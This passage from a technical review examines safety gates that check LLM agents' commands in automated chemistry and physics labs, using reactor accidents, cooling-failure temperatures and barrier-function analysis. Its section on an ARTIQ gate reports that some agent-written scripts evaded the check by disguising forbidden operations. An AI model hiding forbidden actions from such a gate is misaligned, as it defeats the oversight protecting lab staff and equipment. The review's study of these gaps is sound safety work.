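| Request | Logs the change that the agent wants and its reasons | 50 mL over ten minutes |
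| Lock | Reserves the equipment and records the sensor readings | No other agent can use the pump or vessel |
| Simulate | Runs the change in a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory | Predicts the temperature during and after the dose |
| Test | Compares the prediction with the limits | Blocks the dose if the mixture would get too hot |
| Execute | Sends the command and watches the sensors | Stops the pump if readings depart far from the prediction |
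| Confirm | Checks the result and releases the lock | Checks that 50 mL arrived |

If a phase fails, the software aborts the operation, and someone has to acknowledge the failure and analyse its cause before the next attempt. This would prevent the automatic retries that are risky in a Grignard preparation. The proposal also calls for a rollback, like a database undoing a half-finished transaction, but a robot cannot take halide back out of a mixture. After an aborted dose, the record therefore has to include whatever amount the pump delivered.

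The confirmation must also be defined carefully. If the target is "50 mL added", the software can confirm the dose and release the lock before any of it has reacted. The next request then starts from new sensor readings, which may not show the unreacted material, so the software has to carry the unreacted amount over from one transaction to the next.

### The path as well as the target

*Safe-SDL* requires the simulation to check every state on the way to the target as well as the target itself. In the Chemputer example, the flask's bath is at 20 °C, and ten doses reacting at once would heat the mixture to 120 °C. Half an hour later, the mixture would be back within a degree of 20 °C with all the reagent consumed, so a check of the final state alone would miss the overheating.

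The normal path can also look safe even if a fault along it would be dangerous, as with the slow reaction in that flask. The simulation therefore has to test the effect of a cooling failure at each point on the path. The framework calls for the digital twin to model possible failures, but it mentions a complete cooling failure only in its section on high-temperature materials, where the equipment has to withstand the resulting temperature. Its sample limits for chemical synthesis cover temperature, heating rate, pressure, compatibility, ventilation and the total energy of the chemicals in the facility, but none limits the amount of unreacted reagent in a vessel.

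To save time, the framework would use simple models for routine operations, including chemical models that assume equilibrium. These calculate the mixture's composition after the reaction has gone as far as it can. Such a model may adequately predict the immediate heating from a dose, but it then treats the dose as consumed, so it cannot represent a dormant vessel. Dosing would therefore need the detailed reaction models that the framework reserves for high-risk operations, even when the laboratory has run the same recipe many times.

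Comparing readings with predictions during execution is probably the design's best protection against a reaction that starts late. If the model predicts that the mixture will warm by 10 K and the temperature doesn't rise, the software stops the pump. This works only if the predicted warming is clearly larger than the permitted deviation. With a slow feed and strong cooling, the vessel may warm by less than a degree even when the reaction is running, and the software would then have to compare heat flows instead of temperatures.

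### A prevented runaway without a reaction

*Safe-SDL* describes one thermal intervention that it calls documented. In its timeline, an agent asks to inject a catalyst all at once to finish a reaction quickly. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command and suggests slower addition. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. This plan passes, and the temperature stays within limits.

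The account names the platform, UniLabOS, but not the reaction or the catalyst, and it gives no date, vessel size or measured data. The cited paper, *UniLabOS* (2025), reports four demonstrations: a liquid-handling workstation, an organic synthesis, a battery electrolyte facility and a water electrolyser. None of them includes a prevented runaway or a simulation of reaction heat. The organic synthesis would have been a natural place for one because it involved adding a Grignard reagent to an aldehyde, but the paper reports only the apparatus, the procedure and 5.3 g of pure product.

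Before executing a command, the platform itself checks for collisions, impossible movements and breaches of the protocol, and its liquid-handling simulator tracks volumes. The platform updates its record of a transfer only after the device confirms the movement and a sensor, if available, confirms the result. This could reveal that a solvent is missing, as it was at Cork, but it does not predict temperature.

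The software did make a real intervention on the electrolyser. When dissolved solids in the water rose to 1,965 parts per million, it switched from a constant current of 1,500 mA to a constant voltage, and the measured current fell to about 690 mA. This protected the electrolyser's catalyst. However, the software was responding to a reading and had not simulated the command beforehand.

According to its closing notes, *Safe-SDL* will include deployment results in future versions, and its conceptual diagrams were made with image-generation tools. In October, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) still called the Safe-SDL gate "proposed" in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*. The Safe-SDL and UniLabOS papers share several institutions, so the timeline may be based on an unpublished event. On the published record, though, the timeline only illustrates how the design should work and is not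 evidence that it has worked. The framework's other main support is a set of benchmarks on which language models often miss laboratory hazards. These results are a good reason to want such a gate, but the benchmarks do not test whether a gate would catch the hazards that the models miss.

The timeline also has a chemical problem. A catalyst speeds up a reaction and stays in the mixture afterwards. If both reactants were already in the vessel, all the energy the reaction could release as heat was there before the first drop of catalyst. Adding the catalyst slowly would limit how fast the heat came out while the cooling worked. But if the cooling failed, stopping the addition would not stop the reaction, because the catalyst already in the vessel would keep speeding it up.

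In that case, the cooling-failure temperature would have been at least 300 °C under either plan, since the simulation predicted that much even with the cooling running. The drop-by-drop plan would therefore also have failed a test that included a cooling failure. Slow addition would have been the right remedy if the agent had been adding a reactant that the reaction consumed promptly. The published account doesn't say what else was in the vessel, so readers can't tell whether the approved plan was safe.

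### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

The simulation runs once, before the command. While the command runs, the framework relies on control barrier functions. The designer chooses a safety margin h, such as the number of degrees below a limit, and the controller must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a constant that sets how quickly the margin may shrink. If γ is 0.1 per minute, a margin of 10 K may shrink by at most 1 K per minute, and a margin of 5 K by half that. The permitted rate falls to zero at the limit, so h never becomes negative. If the agent requests a setting that breaks the condition, the software substitutes the nearest setting that satisfies it. An agent that asks for a feed of 3% of the charge per minute might get 2%.

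The guarantee holds only if the equipment has a setting that satisfies the condition in every safe state. For a reactor, *Safe-SDL* proposes h = Tmax − T, with cooling as the only thing the controller can adjust. The condition then becomes

dT/dt ≤ γ·(Tmax − T)

The earlier mixture is at 60 °C and its limit is 100 °C. With γ at 0.1 per minute, the condition lets it warm by at most 4 K per minute. If it is already warming by 5 K per minute with the cooling valve fully open, no setting satisfies the condition, even though the mixture is 40 K below its limit. The temperature margin is therefore a valid barrier only if something else limits the amount of unreacted reagent.

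### Why a temperature barrier misses the pump

Letting the same barrier adjust the dosing pump is not enough if the feed is at the temperature of the mixture, because a faster pump does not immediately change dT/dt. It first increases the amount of reagent, which speeds up the reaction, and the faster reaction then heats the mixture. *Safe-SDL* lists reagent addition among a reactor's possible inputs and notes that the method assumes the inputs have enough influence on the variables that matter for safety, but it does not work through the case of dosing.

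Control engineers describe this delay with the relative degree, which *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines as the number of times one has to differentiate h before the input appears. For temperature, the relative degree is one when the input is heat removal and two when it is dosing. The usual remedy, explained in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), is to differentiate again and impose a condition on both the margin and its rate of change. For a moving machine, this means that the safe distance depends on speed.

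The remedy fails while the reaction is dormant. It requires the input to have a real effect on the second derivative, and *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) assumes that this effect is never zero. Here the effect is the extra heating from a little more reagent, which is almost zero in a dormant reaction, so the condition would allow any feed rate. The condition would become strict when the reaction started, but the pump could then only stop, because it cannot remove reagent. Even for a reaction that starts promptly, this barrier needs accurate rate constants.

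*High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2021) is about finding a smaller region, inside the safe one, where equipment with limited power can keep the system. The cooling-failure temperature, Tcf, defines such a region for a reactor. In a reaction that gives off heat, Tcf is never below the actual temperature, so keeping Tcf under the limit also keeps the mixture under it.

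### The reaction rate cancels

The derivation is simplest if the mass m and the specific heat capacity cp are constant and the feed arrives at the temperature of the mixture. Let q be the heat that the reaction releases per minute and Qc the heat that the jacket removes per minute. The heat balance is then

dT/dt = q/(m·cp) − Qc/(m·cp)

Accumulation X rises by f, the fraction of the total charge that the pump adds per minute, and falls as the reaction consumes reagent. Complete reaction of the charge would release heat equal to m·cp·ΔTad. A heat release of q therefore means that the reaction consumes the fraction q/(m·cp·ΔTad) per minute, and

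dX/dt = f − q/(m·cp·ΔTad)

With constant mass, Tcf = T + X·ΔTad. Its rate of change is dT/dt plus ΔTad times dX/dt:

dTcf/dt = q/(m·cp) − Qc/(m·cp) + f·ΔTad − q/(m·cp)

The two terms in q cancel, which leaves

dTcf/dt = f·ΔTad − Qc/(m·cp)

The reaction turns the chemical energy of the unreacted reagent into heat in the mixture. Tcf already includes both, so it does not depend on whether the reaction is fast, slow or dormant. Dosing raises Tcf and heat removal lowers it.

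The pump now appears in the first derivative, with a coefficient that does not depend on whether the reaction has started. With h = Tmax − Tcf, the barrier condition gives a maximum dosing rate:

f ≤ [γ·(Tmax − Tcf) + Qc/(m·cp)] / ΔTad

Unless the jacket is heating the mixture, stopping the pump satisfies the condition even if the cooling has failed, because Tcf then stays constant.

### A maximum dosing rate

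An invented case with numbers from the Grignard example shows the size of the effect. The temperature limit is the solvent's boiling point, 66 °C, and the adiabatic temperature rise is 120 K. Each vessel holds 1 kg of mixture with a specific heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg·K). The jacket is at 35 °C, and γ is 0.1 per minute.

| | Working vessel | Dormant vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the mixture | 45 °C | 35 °C |
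| Unreacted share of the charge | 9.2% | 17.5% |
| Cooling-failure temperature | 56 °C | 56 °C |
| Heat removed | 40 W, or 1.2 K per minute | None |
| Maximum dosing rate | 1.8% of the charge per minute | 0.8% of the charge per minute |

A barrier on temperature alone would give the dormant vessel the larger margin, 31 K against 21 K. With the barrier on Tcf, both vessels have the same margin of 10 K, and their dosing rates differ because the working vessel is losing heat.

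As dosing continues, the limit in the dormant vessel keeps falling. That vessel can take at most another 8.3% of the charge, however long the agent waits. If Tcf in the working vessel reached 66 °C while the jacket still removed 40 W, the pump could continue at 1% per minute, the rate at which the feed adds as much heat as the jacket removes.

The formula assumes that the controller can adjust the pump continuously. If the controller set the dormant vessel's feed to the maximum and then left it there, the feed would use up the whole 10 K margin in ten minutes. So if an agent commands a fixed volume, either the command must be simulated as well, or the barrier must control the pump throughout the dose.

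The working vessel's limit also relies on cooling that can fail. At 66 °C and 1% per minute, each minute between the cooling failure and the pump stopping would push Tcf a further 1.2 K above the boiling point. If the software needs two minutes to detect the failure, the designer should set Tmax at least 2.4 K lower. An agent that optimises for speed will probably operate close to this limit. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) simulates a polymerisation reactor and also limits the temperature after a complete cooling failure. In that simulation, optimising for economic goals held the reactor at its upper temperature limit for most of the batch.

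Assuming constant mass is unsafe in semi-batch operation. In the Grignard example, the vessel starts at 70% of its final mass. Under the simple formula, about 26% of the charge could enter a dormant vessel, and the true Tcf would then be about 75 °C, well above the boiling point. The designer corrects for this by multiplying f·ΔTad by the final mass divided by the present mass, as in the full formula for Tcf. The reaction rate still cancels. A feed colder than Tcf lowers Tcf slightly, so leaving out that effect is safe.

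### Side reactions, gas, heating and bad readings

The derivation includes only the heat of the intended reaction. To allow for decomposition, the designer has to set Tmax low enough for the mixture actually in the vessel, as the Huddersfield and Cork accidents showed. A mixture that decomposes slowly also needs a time limit, because it can run away even with the pump off.

Gas is a separate hazard because it can burst a closed vessel at a temperature that is otherwise safe for the mixture. A gas-producing reaction needs its own barrier, either on pressure or on how much gas the unreacted reagent could still produce relative to the vent's capacity.

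Heating commands need the same check as dosing commands, as in the Grignard example. When the jacket is warmer than the mixture, Qc is negative and Tcf rises even with the pump off. With a margin of 10 K and no dosing, the condition allows about 33 W of heating in the 1 kg vessel.

The equation no longer includes the reaction rate, but the software still needs the current value of Tcf. It can start from a known value, add the effect of each dose and subtract the heat removed. This method is similar to the calorimetry of Ubrich and colleagues and needs no rate constants, but its errors build up. Over a whole batch, the jacket removes heat equivalent to about 120 K. If the software overestimates heat removal by 10%, it underestimates Tcf by about 12 K by the end, which is more than the margin in the example. The software can correct part of this error because Tcf cannot be below the measured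 temperature, but a cold vessel with unreacted reagent would still look safer than it is.

A chemical measurement can provide an independent check if it identifies the compound correctly. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis in which mass spectrometry could not distinguish the product from a by-product of the same mass. The system continued and made a complex mixture. The remedy was to add NMR, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass. If a shield misidentified a by-product as the intended product, its estimate of the heat released by the reaction could also be wrong.

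### Simulating a script without the physics

The trapped-ion laboratory has a working gate that also simulates commands before they run, but its check is much narrower. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* describes how the software runs the agent's whole script on simulated devices, records every operation the script would perform, and compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with the limits for that device. The simulation can catch a value that a loop gradually raises past its limit, which a check of the script's text could miss, but it does not model how the ions respond.

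Within that scope, the gate performed well in a test with 1,932 scripts. It blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit and approved all 631 scripts that represented normal calibration work. Some scripts evaded the check by disguising forbidden operations, and the researchers list these gaps.

Some of the gate's design choices suit this laboratory but would be dangerous in a chemical one. The gate ignores values left over from earlier scripts because an earlier review or an operator already approved them. It also stores its approval of each script and skips the simulation if the agent submits an identical one. In the opening example, portion twenty-one is an identical script, so the gate would approve it without a simulation. A chemical gate has to simulate every request from the current state of the vessel, even when the script is unchanged.

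The gate also cannot fully check scripts that respond to measurements, because its simulated light detector always returns a count of zero and the simulation therefore follows only one branch. The software rejects scripts in which it detects a decision based on a measurement. This restriction matters little in calibration, where the operations are usually fixed in advance. In dosing, the same policy would reject a program that waits for evidence of a reaction but accept one that adds twelve doses on a timer. A chemical simulator would need to run the first program with several possible readings, including those expected if the reaction never starts.

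Google's VERID, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, comes closer to this. Before executing each block of commands, it copies its current record of the laboratory and simulates the block on the copy. The record persists from one block to the next, even after a fault. In one test, the simulation stopped a robot from lowering eight pipette tips, which span at least 72.0 mm, into a trough 71.2 mm long. The software tracks volumes, positions, elapsed time and chemical compatibility, but the tests used only dyes and water.

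Even those tests exposed a difference between the simulated liquid and the real one. A robot was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each step of a serial dilution. The pipette worked at the bottom of each well, where dense dye had settled, so about 70% of the dye moved to the next well instead of 50%. The volumes were correct, and the error became visible only when the agent read the measured concentrations and a person watched the video. A thermal simulation that assumes good mixing could be wrong in the same way about a reagent that has settled out of the reaction.

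## Reactor controllers that predict the effect of the next dose

Long before the Safe-SDL proposal, control engineers were using model predictive control to simulate doses before pumping them. The software uses a model of the process to compare possible plans, carries out the start of the best one and then plans again. For a semi-batch reactor, the plan is a schedule of feed rates, and the software can test at every step whether the reactor would stay safe if cooling failed.

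Prediction helps only if the model is accurate enough. In a comparison from June 2026, a predictive controller with wrong parameters overheated a simulated reactor in all ten adverse runs, while a simple rule that used no model kept the reactor within its limits every time.

### Testing a feed plan against a cooling failure

A controller of this kind repeats the following steps, typically every minute or two.

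1. Estimate the process state from the latest measurements.
2. Propose a feed rate for each step of the prediction horizon, which is the period the simulation covers.
3. Simulate the plan with working cooling. Reject it if the mixture gets too hot or the reaction releases more heat than the jacket can remove.
4. At each simulated step, suppose that the cooling fails and the pump stops. Reject the plan if the mixture would then get too hot.
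5. Choose the fastest of the remaining plans.
6. Carry out only its first step, then start again.

The controller discards the rest of the plan because the next measurement may contradict the predictions behind it.

The cooling-failure test needs little computing. If only the intended reaction matters, the formula for the cooling-failure temperature Tcf gives the answer without a second simulation. If the mixture can decompose, the software also has to simulate the hot mixture over time.

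A shield that checks an agent's command only has to simulate the proposed dose followed by no further dosing, rather than search for the fastest plan. If the dose passes and the model is right, stopping the pump afterwards will always be safe.

### The feed profile of 1999

Engineers calculated the effect of cooling failures before they built the calculation into controllers. According to Ubrich and colleagues, Gygax introduced the highest Tcf over a batch as a measure of risk in 1988, and several companies later adopted it. In 1998, Abel and Marquardt published a predictive controller for semi-batch reactors with explicit safety requirements. A year later, Ubrich and colleagues worked out how the best feed rate changes over a batch when both Tcf and the available cooling are limited.

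The pump runs at full speed until the process reaches one of the limits, then at whatever rate keeps the process at that limit. If Tcf was the active limit, the pump can return to full speed once the fed reactant is in excess, and stay there until the whole charge has been added. In simulations, Ubrich and colleagues compared this profile with the best constant feed. With constant coolant temperature, the profile raised conversion after 24 hours from 59 to 71%. In a different reaction at constant temperature, it raised conversion after 30 hours from 73 to 92%.

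Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues tested such a profile in a laboratory calorimeter the same year (*Optimal Feed Profile for a Second Order Reaction in a Semi-Batch Reactor*). They used the reaction from their heat-balance experiment, 2-butanol with propionic anhydride at 70 °C, and first measured its kinetics at three temperatures with a calorimeter, a Raman probe and an infrared probe. From these data they calculated a feed that would keep Tcf at about 132 °C, the lowest boiling point among the products. Because a smoothly changing feed is hard to achieve in production, they replaced it with a series of constant flows.

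The pump followed this schedule without feedback, so the result depended on the rate constant. In simulation, the peak Tcf rose from 132 to 136 °C when the reaction was 5% slower than expected, and to 135.5 °C when the first step overfed by 5%. The researchers therefore calculated the schedule for the real run with a limit of 127 °C, and Tcf stayed below 132 °C. Productivity was more than 30% higher than with a constant feed. If productivity means output per hour of reaction, the batch took about a quarter less time.

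The 5 °C margin is small. If the effect on Tcf is proportional to the error in the reaction rate, the margin covers an error of 6 or 7%. When the reaction is faster than expected, less reagent is left unreacted, so a fixed schedule keeps Tcf lower than necessary and wastes time. In one simulation of a faster reaction, feedback raised the conversion from 71 to 75%. A slower reaction is more dangerous because more reagent is still in the vessel when each new portion arrives, which raises Tcf.

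### A controller for plants without kinetic data

In *Optimizing Adaptive Calorimetric Model Predictive Control of a Benchmark Semi-Batch Reaction Process* (2002), Cruse, Marquardt and colleagues describe a controller for plants that make many products and cannot afford a detailed model of each. The researchers, from RWTH Aachen University and the chemicals company Bayer, based their simulated reactor on several real production processes whose details Bayer kept secret.

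The reactor starts with 8.1 tonnes of one reactant and 19.7 tonnes of solvent. The controller has to hold the mixture at 70 °C and add 5 tonnes of feed as quickly as possible while keeping Tcf below 85 °C. Every two minutes, it plans 24 minutes ahead and chooses the plan with the lowest cost:

cost = a × (sum of squared deviations from 70 °C) − b × (amount fed)

The constants a and b set the balance between steady temperature and speed. The limit on Tcf is separate, so the controller cannot exceed it to feed faster.

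A 24-minute horizon is short for a batch that lasts many hours, but it is sufficient here because the process has one reaction, the temperature is constant, and conversion is the only requirement at the end of the batch. Feeding as fast as the limits allow at each moment therefore gives the fastest batch. A process in which early feeding could spoil the final product would need a forecast of the whole batch.

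When the kinetics are unknown, the controller estimates the present heat release from the reactor and jacket temperatures. It then assumes that future heat release will be proportional to the amount of unreacted reagent:

future heat release = present heat release × (future unreacted amount / present unreacted amount)

A dormant vessel is releasing no heat, so this model predicts that no future dose will release any. A temperature limit alone would therefore never stop the pump, but the Tcf limit would, because the controller counts reagent as reacted only when it detects the corresponding heat.

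In simulation, the controller performed about as well with a 10% error in the kinetic parameters as with an accurate model, and Cruse and colleagues report similar results with unknown kinetics. The controller's main weakness was its heat estimate. Errors in that estimate carry over into the record of unreacted reagent and then into Tcf. Because the batch runs at the Tcf limit for a long time, these errors either slow the feed or let in too much reagent.

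Bayer also tested the controller at a real plant, but Cruse and colleagues left those results for a later publication. The test shows that a plant could run such a controller, but not how well it worked. The published physical results described here therefore come from the Lausanne laboratory, which used a reaction that was slow but started without delay.

### A simple rule against two predictors

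Chenchen Zhou and Jose Matias of KU Leuven in Belgium compared prediction with a much simpler method in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*. Their rule increases the feed when the temperature controller's cooling demand is below 95% of capacity and reduces the feed when demand is above 95%.

The cooling request can exceed 100%, so it still shows how far the cooling falls short after the valve is fully open. The flow that Synthron's operator watched did not show this shortfall.

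The simulated reactor polymerised 3,250 kg of a gaseous monomer at 78 °C and had an emergency trip at 100 °C. The rule controlled the initiator feed and lowered the monomer pressure when cooling was insufficient. Both predictive controllers used the same model, predicted 30 minutes ahead and updated their plans every 30 seconds. One used fixed values for the heat of reaction and the heat transfer to the jacket, while the other updated both values every second from temperature and pressure readings.

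Zhou and Matias ran each controller five times in each of four scenarios, with different sensor noise in each run. In the adverse scenarios, the reaction released 20% more heat than the model assumed and the jacket transferred 20% less. One adverse scenario also included the gel effect, in which polymerisation accelerates as the mixture thickens. The predictors' model omitted that effect. The table shows how many batches met the specifications and how long those batches took on average.

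| Simulated reactor | Simple rule | Predictor with fixed values | Predictor with updated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | 5 of 5; 3.73 h | 5 of 5; 3.71 h | 5 of 5; 3.71 h |
| Less heat, better heat transfer | 5 of 5; 3.71 h | 1 of 5; 3.85 h | 5 of 5; 3.68 h |
| More heat, worse heat transfer | 5 of 5; 4.28 h | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5; 4.23 h |
| The same, with the gel effect | 5 of 5; 4.15 h | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5; 4.09 h |

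The predictor with fixed values tripped in all ten adverse runs, where the ratio of heat release to heat transfer was 1.5 times the model's value. New measurements throughout each run corrected the controller's starting point, but each new plan still used the same wrong values. Updating the values solved the problem and gave batches 0.7 to 1.4% shorter than the rule did.

The comparison has other limitations besides being a simulation. Zhou and Matias had already checked the rule's settings in three of the four scenarios, although with different noise. When they tripled the noise and doubled the actuators' response times, both the rule and the updating predictor exceeded the temperature limit by up to 0.4 °C in the adverse scenario. No scenario included a cooling failure.

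A dormant reaction needs no cooling, so the cooling request also cannot reveal it. With a liquid feed, the rule would then speed up the pump. The simulated reactor has some protection because its monomer is a gas. Unreacted monomer would raise the pressure to its setpoint, and the pressure controller would stop the monomer feed.

In a separate simulation, Zhou and Matias returned to the constant-temperature example from 1999 and used an ordinary feedback controller to keep Tcf just below its limit. The controller reached 92.0% conversion, compared with 92.2% for the calculated optimum. Prediction therefore added very little once the software had a value for Tcf.

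Tcf is hard to estimate accurately. In this example, complete reaction of the charge could heat the mixture by about 409 K, so misjudging the unreacted amount by 1% of the charge shifts the estimate of Tcf by about 4 K. Zhou and Matias checked their controller's settings for a measurement error of only 0.02 K. In practice, an estimate based on heat flow would need a much larger margin.

### Errors in rate, chemistry and horizon

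A hypothetical flask with the numbers from the Safe-SDL example shows how a prediction can fail. The mixture is at 35 °C and its limit is 66 °C. Complete reaction of the charge would heat the mixture by 120 K, so at most 26% of the charge can be unreacted.

Suppose the model assumes that 10% of the unreacted reagent reacts each minute. It predicts that a constant feed of 2.5% of the charge per minute will keep Tcf just below 65 °C. If only 5% actually reacts each minute, Tcf reaches 87 °C by the end of the feed.

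Replanning from measured heat reduces the error. At the limit, the controller would feed about 2.6% per minute because it predicts that the same amount will react. Tcf can overshoot by about 7 K if the controller corrects its estimate every five minutes, and by about 1.5 K if it does so every minute. Replanning does not help if the controller calculates the unreacted amount from the same wrong rate instead of from measured heat.

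A side reaction missing from the controller's model can also make the measured estimate wrong. If 10% of the charge reacts in an unintended way that releases twice as much heat per mole, the controller counts 20% as reacted. It therefore overlooks unreacted reagent that could heat the flask by 12 K.

A decomposition that becomes fast only at high temperature is harder to detect, because it has little effect on readings during normal operation. The updating predictor handled the gel effect, probably because the extra heat changed the readings while the controller could still respond. The same updates would have given little information about the decomposition at Huddersfield until the mixture was hot.

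The prediction horizon can also be too short. Suppose the reaction in the flask will start at minute 40 and the model predicts this correctly, but the controller simulates only the next 24 minutes and checks only the predicted temperature. The pump adds 2% of the charge per minute. For the first 16 minutes, every simulation ends before the reaction starts and shows no heating. By then the flask holds 32% of the charge, and stopping the pump can't prevent that amount from heating the flask to 73 °C if the reaction releases heat faster than the jacket removes it.

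With the cooling-failure test, the controller would stop the feed just before minute 13, however short its horizon. A longer horizon would be a poor substitute for the test, because the delay is rarely known in advance, as with the Grignard reactions.

Some processes, such as Synthron's, fail the cooling-failure test even in a normal batch. The controller for such a process has to predict how quickly the reaction will release heat, so an error in the predicted rate or a short prediction horizon becomes dangerous again.

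### Planning for more than one model

Bonvin and Srinivasan (2001), in *Measurement-based Optimization in the Batch Chemical Industry*, call the models available to industry poor and recommend relying more on measurements. Rossi, Manenti and colleagues (2017), in *Combined dynamic optimization, optimal control and online runaway detection & prevention*, write that accurate models are hard to obtain because batch processes often involve several phases and complex reactions.

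According to Kanavalau, Masters and colleagues, existing control systems for batch reactors cannot detect a runaway, so plants rely on low reaction temperatures for safety. Predictive controllers let plants run reactors more intensively, but the mismatch between model and plant then becomes crucial. Low temperature also doesn't reliably protect a reactor during a feed, as the overcooled batch at Huddersfield showed.

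A controller can allow for uncertainty in its model by testing each plan against many possible versions of that model. A scenario-based controller simulates the plan with several sets of parameters, while a worst-case controller searches a range for the most harmful values. Kühl, Diehl and colleagues applied an approximate worst-case form of nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC) to the 2-butanol reaction, with a constraint for total cooling failure, in *Robust NMPC for a Benchmark Fed-Batch Reactor with Runaway Conditions* (2007). In *NMPC-based control scheme for a semi-batch reactor under parameter uncertainty* (2020), Kummer, Nagy and Varga also designed a controller for uncertain parameters.

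The set of models should include both fast and slow reactions, because the two kinds of reaction exceed different limits. Suppose the flask's jacket can cool the mixture by 2 K per minute.

| Reaction in the flask | What limits the feed | Largest constant feed |
|---|---|---|
| Reagent reacts as it arrives | Jacket capacity | 1.7% of the charge per minute |
| 5% of the unreacted reagent reacts each minute | Cooling-failure temperature | 1.3% of the charge per minute |
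| No reaction | Cooling-failure temperature | Any rate, but only 26% of the charge in total |

A controller that tested only the fast reaction would choose 1.7% per minute, which is too fast for the slow one. If it tested only the slow reaction, it might not detect that the jacket had lost half its capacity, since a slow reaction can mask the loss at first.

If a reaction can start late, the set has to include the case of no reaction. Like the cap in the Grignard example, this worst case limits the controller to 26% of the charge until a measurement shows that some of it has reacted. The first and last rows of the table and the dosing limit derived for Safe-SDL don't require a rate constant, but they do require the heat of reaction, the heat capacity and the cooling capacity.

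Ubrich and colleagues recommend overestimating uncertain initial quantities so that the calculation overestimates the risk. This is good advice for reactants, but for a solvent it is safer to underestimate the quantity, as was true at Cork.

Preparing for unlikely cases takes time. To rule out a dormant reaction, for example, the controller may have to pause for a measurement even when the reaction has started normally. In production, engineers can reduce this delay by studying the reaction beforehand. In *Thermal Process Safety Based on Reaction Kinetics and Reactor Dynamics*, Guinand, Dabros and colleagues designed feed profiles from measured kinetics and the reactor's behaviour. They applied the method to the reaction behind the Morton explosion and reported much better control of accumulation with fewer scale-up experiments.

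### A reaction the agent has never run

An agent exploring new chemistry has no measured kinetics, so it cannot reliably predict temperatures during normal operation. It can still use the cooling-failure test if the laboratory can establish an upper limit on the heat of reaction, a lower limit on the heat capacity and a temperature at which the mixture is stable.

Suppose the agent predicts that the full charge will heat the flask by 120 K, but a chemist thinks 180 K is possible. Using 180 K lowers the maximum unreacted amount allowed from 26% to 17% of the charge. The controller adds a first dose of 5%, which could heat the mixture by at most 9 K on the chemist's estimate, and then waits.

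The agent has no useful information about the rate until the first dose reacts, and even then the heat released can have more than one explanation. A 6 K rise in the mixture's temperature could mean that the whole dose reacted with the expected heat of reaction, or that the chemist's higher figure is right and a third of the dose is unreacted. If the software raises the limit to 26% based on the first explanation but the second is correct, the unreacted reagent could later heat the flask above 80 °C.

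Ubrich and colleagues faced the same ambiguity, because 10% of their reactants remained when the heat signal had almost faded. The shield should therefore keep the higher estimate of 180 K until a chemical measurement shows how much of the dose has reacted.

As later doses provide more data, the controller can gradually replace its crude assumptions with a reaction rate fitted to that data. It should still test each plan against the case where the next dose does not react, because a reaction that has run well for an hour can stall.

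Small doses provide little information about decomposition at temperatures the flask has not reached, so the laboratory needs to test a small sample separately. If the mixture is stable and produces no dangerous gas up to 66 °C in that test, the laboratory can also make the first run safer by using less reagent in total. With a sixth of the reagent in the same mass of mixture, complete reaction would heat the flask by at most 30 K, to 65 °C, even if the agent added it all at once.

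## What the cases require of a stateful shield

Only some of the hazards described so far require a predictive controller. At Cork, a reliable record of the vessel's contents would have revealed the missing acetone. For the Synthron batch, a controller would have had to predict how fast the mixture would release heat. The table compares the main cases, including three hypothetical ones. The "last useful stop" is the latest point at which refusing or stopping a command would probably have prevented the accident.

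| Case | Command that looked acceptable | Hidden quantity | Evidence that could reveal it | Last useful stop | Simplest adequate filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Grignard | Another 10 litres of halide | Unreacted halide | No heat after each portion | While the vessel could still absorb a late start | Cap on unreacted halide |
| Huddersfield | Restarting the feed at 25 °C | Unreacted NSA | Temperature, heat flow | Soon after the restart | Minimum dosing temperature |
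| Synthron | Pumping in the initiator | Peak heat output against condenser capacity | Charge record, calorimeter and condenser tests | Just before the initiator | Prediction of peak heat output |
| Iwakuni | Releasing the interlock | Heat trapped in unstirred liquid | Upper thermometers, nitrogen flow | Before the release | Permissive on temperature and stirring |
| Cork | Adding DECC | Missing acetone | Flowmeter, tank level or weight | Just before the DECC | Step order with confirmed contents |
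| Institute | Opening the waste feed | Missing solvent, then accumulated methomyl | Level, circulation, temperature | Early in the 14-hour feed | Step order with confirmed contents |
| Mississippi column | None, because it was shut down | Time spent hot | Thermometer and clock | No command to stop | Timer that triggers isolation of the steam |
| Bleach beaker | Pouring in acid | Bleach already present | Container record | Before the pour | Contents record |
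| Dormant robot flask | Another dose below 30 °C | Unreacted reagent | No warming after a dose | After the first few doses | Evidence from the previous dose |
| Shared chiller | A third reactor's dose | Cooling already committed elsewhere | Shared record of doses | Before the third dose | Shared reservation of cooling |

Most of this evidence was available before the last point at which stopping would have helped. Synthron is an exception because nothing was reacting before the initiator went in, so the evidence had to come from earlier tests. The Huddersfield filter is adequate only for the restart, since it could not have stopped the suspected steam leak.

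### Records, balances and predictions

A record of contents and order is enough when the mistake is a missing, extra or wrong material, as in the Cork, Institute and bleach beaker cases. The record has to include quantities as well as names. The European Commission (2016) describes a resin plant where an operator apparently loaded 40 tonnes of a monomer mixture containing 30 tonnes of the reactive ingredient dicyclopentadiene instead of 20. The runaway reaction killed three people and threw heavy parts up to a kilometre. Checking the ingredient names and the total mass would not have revealed the error.

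The shield needs a balance of heat and reagent when the vessel holds the right materials but nobody knows how much has reacted, as in the French Grignard, Huddersfield and dormant flask cases. The record that Yang and colleagues built into LabGuard could supply the vessel's contents for this balance, but not how far the reaction has progressed.

A cap on the cooling-failure temperature, Tcf, includes a small prediction, but it doesn't account for how fast the reaction releases heat. The shield needs fuller lookahead when that rate matters, as at Synthron, or when a command has indirect effects, as at Iwakuni, where releasing an interlock stopped the nitrogen.

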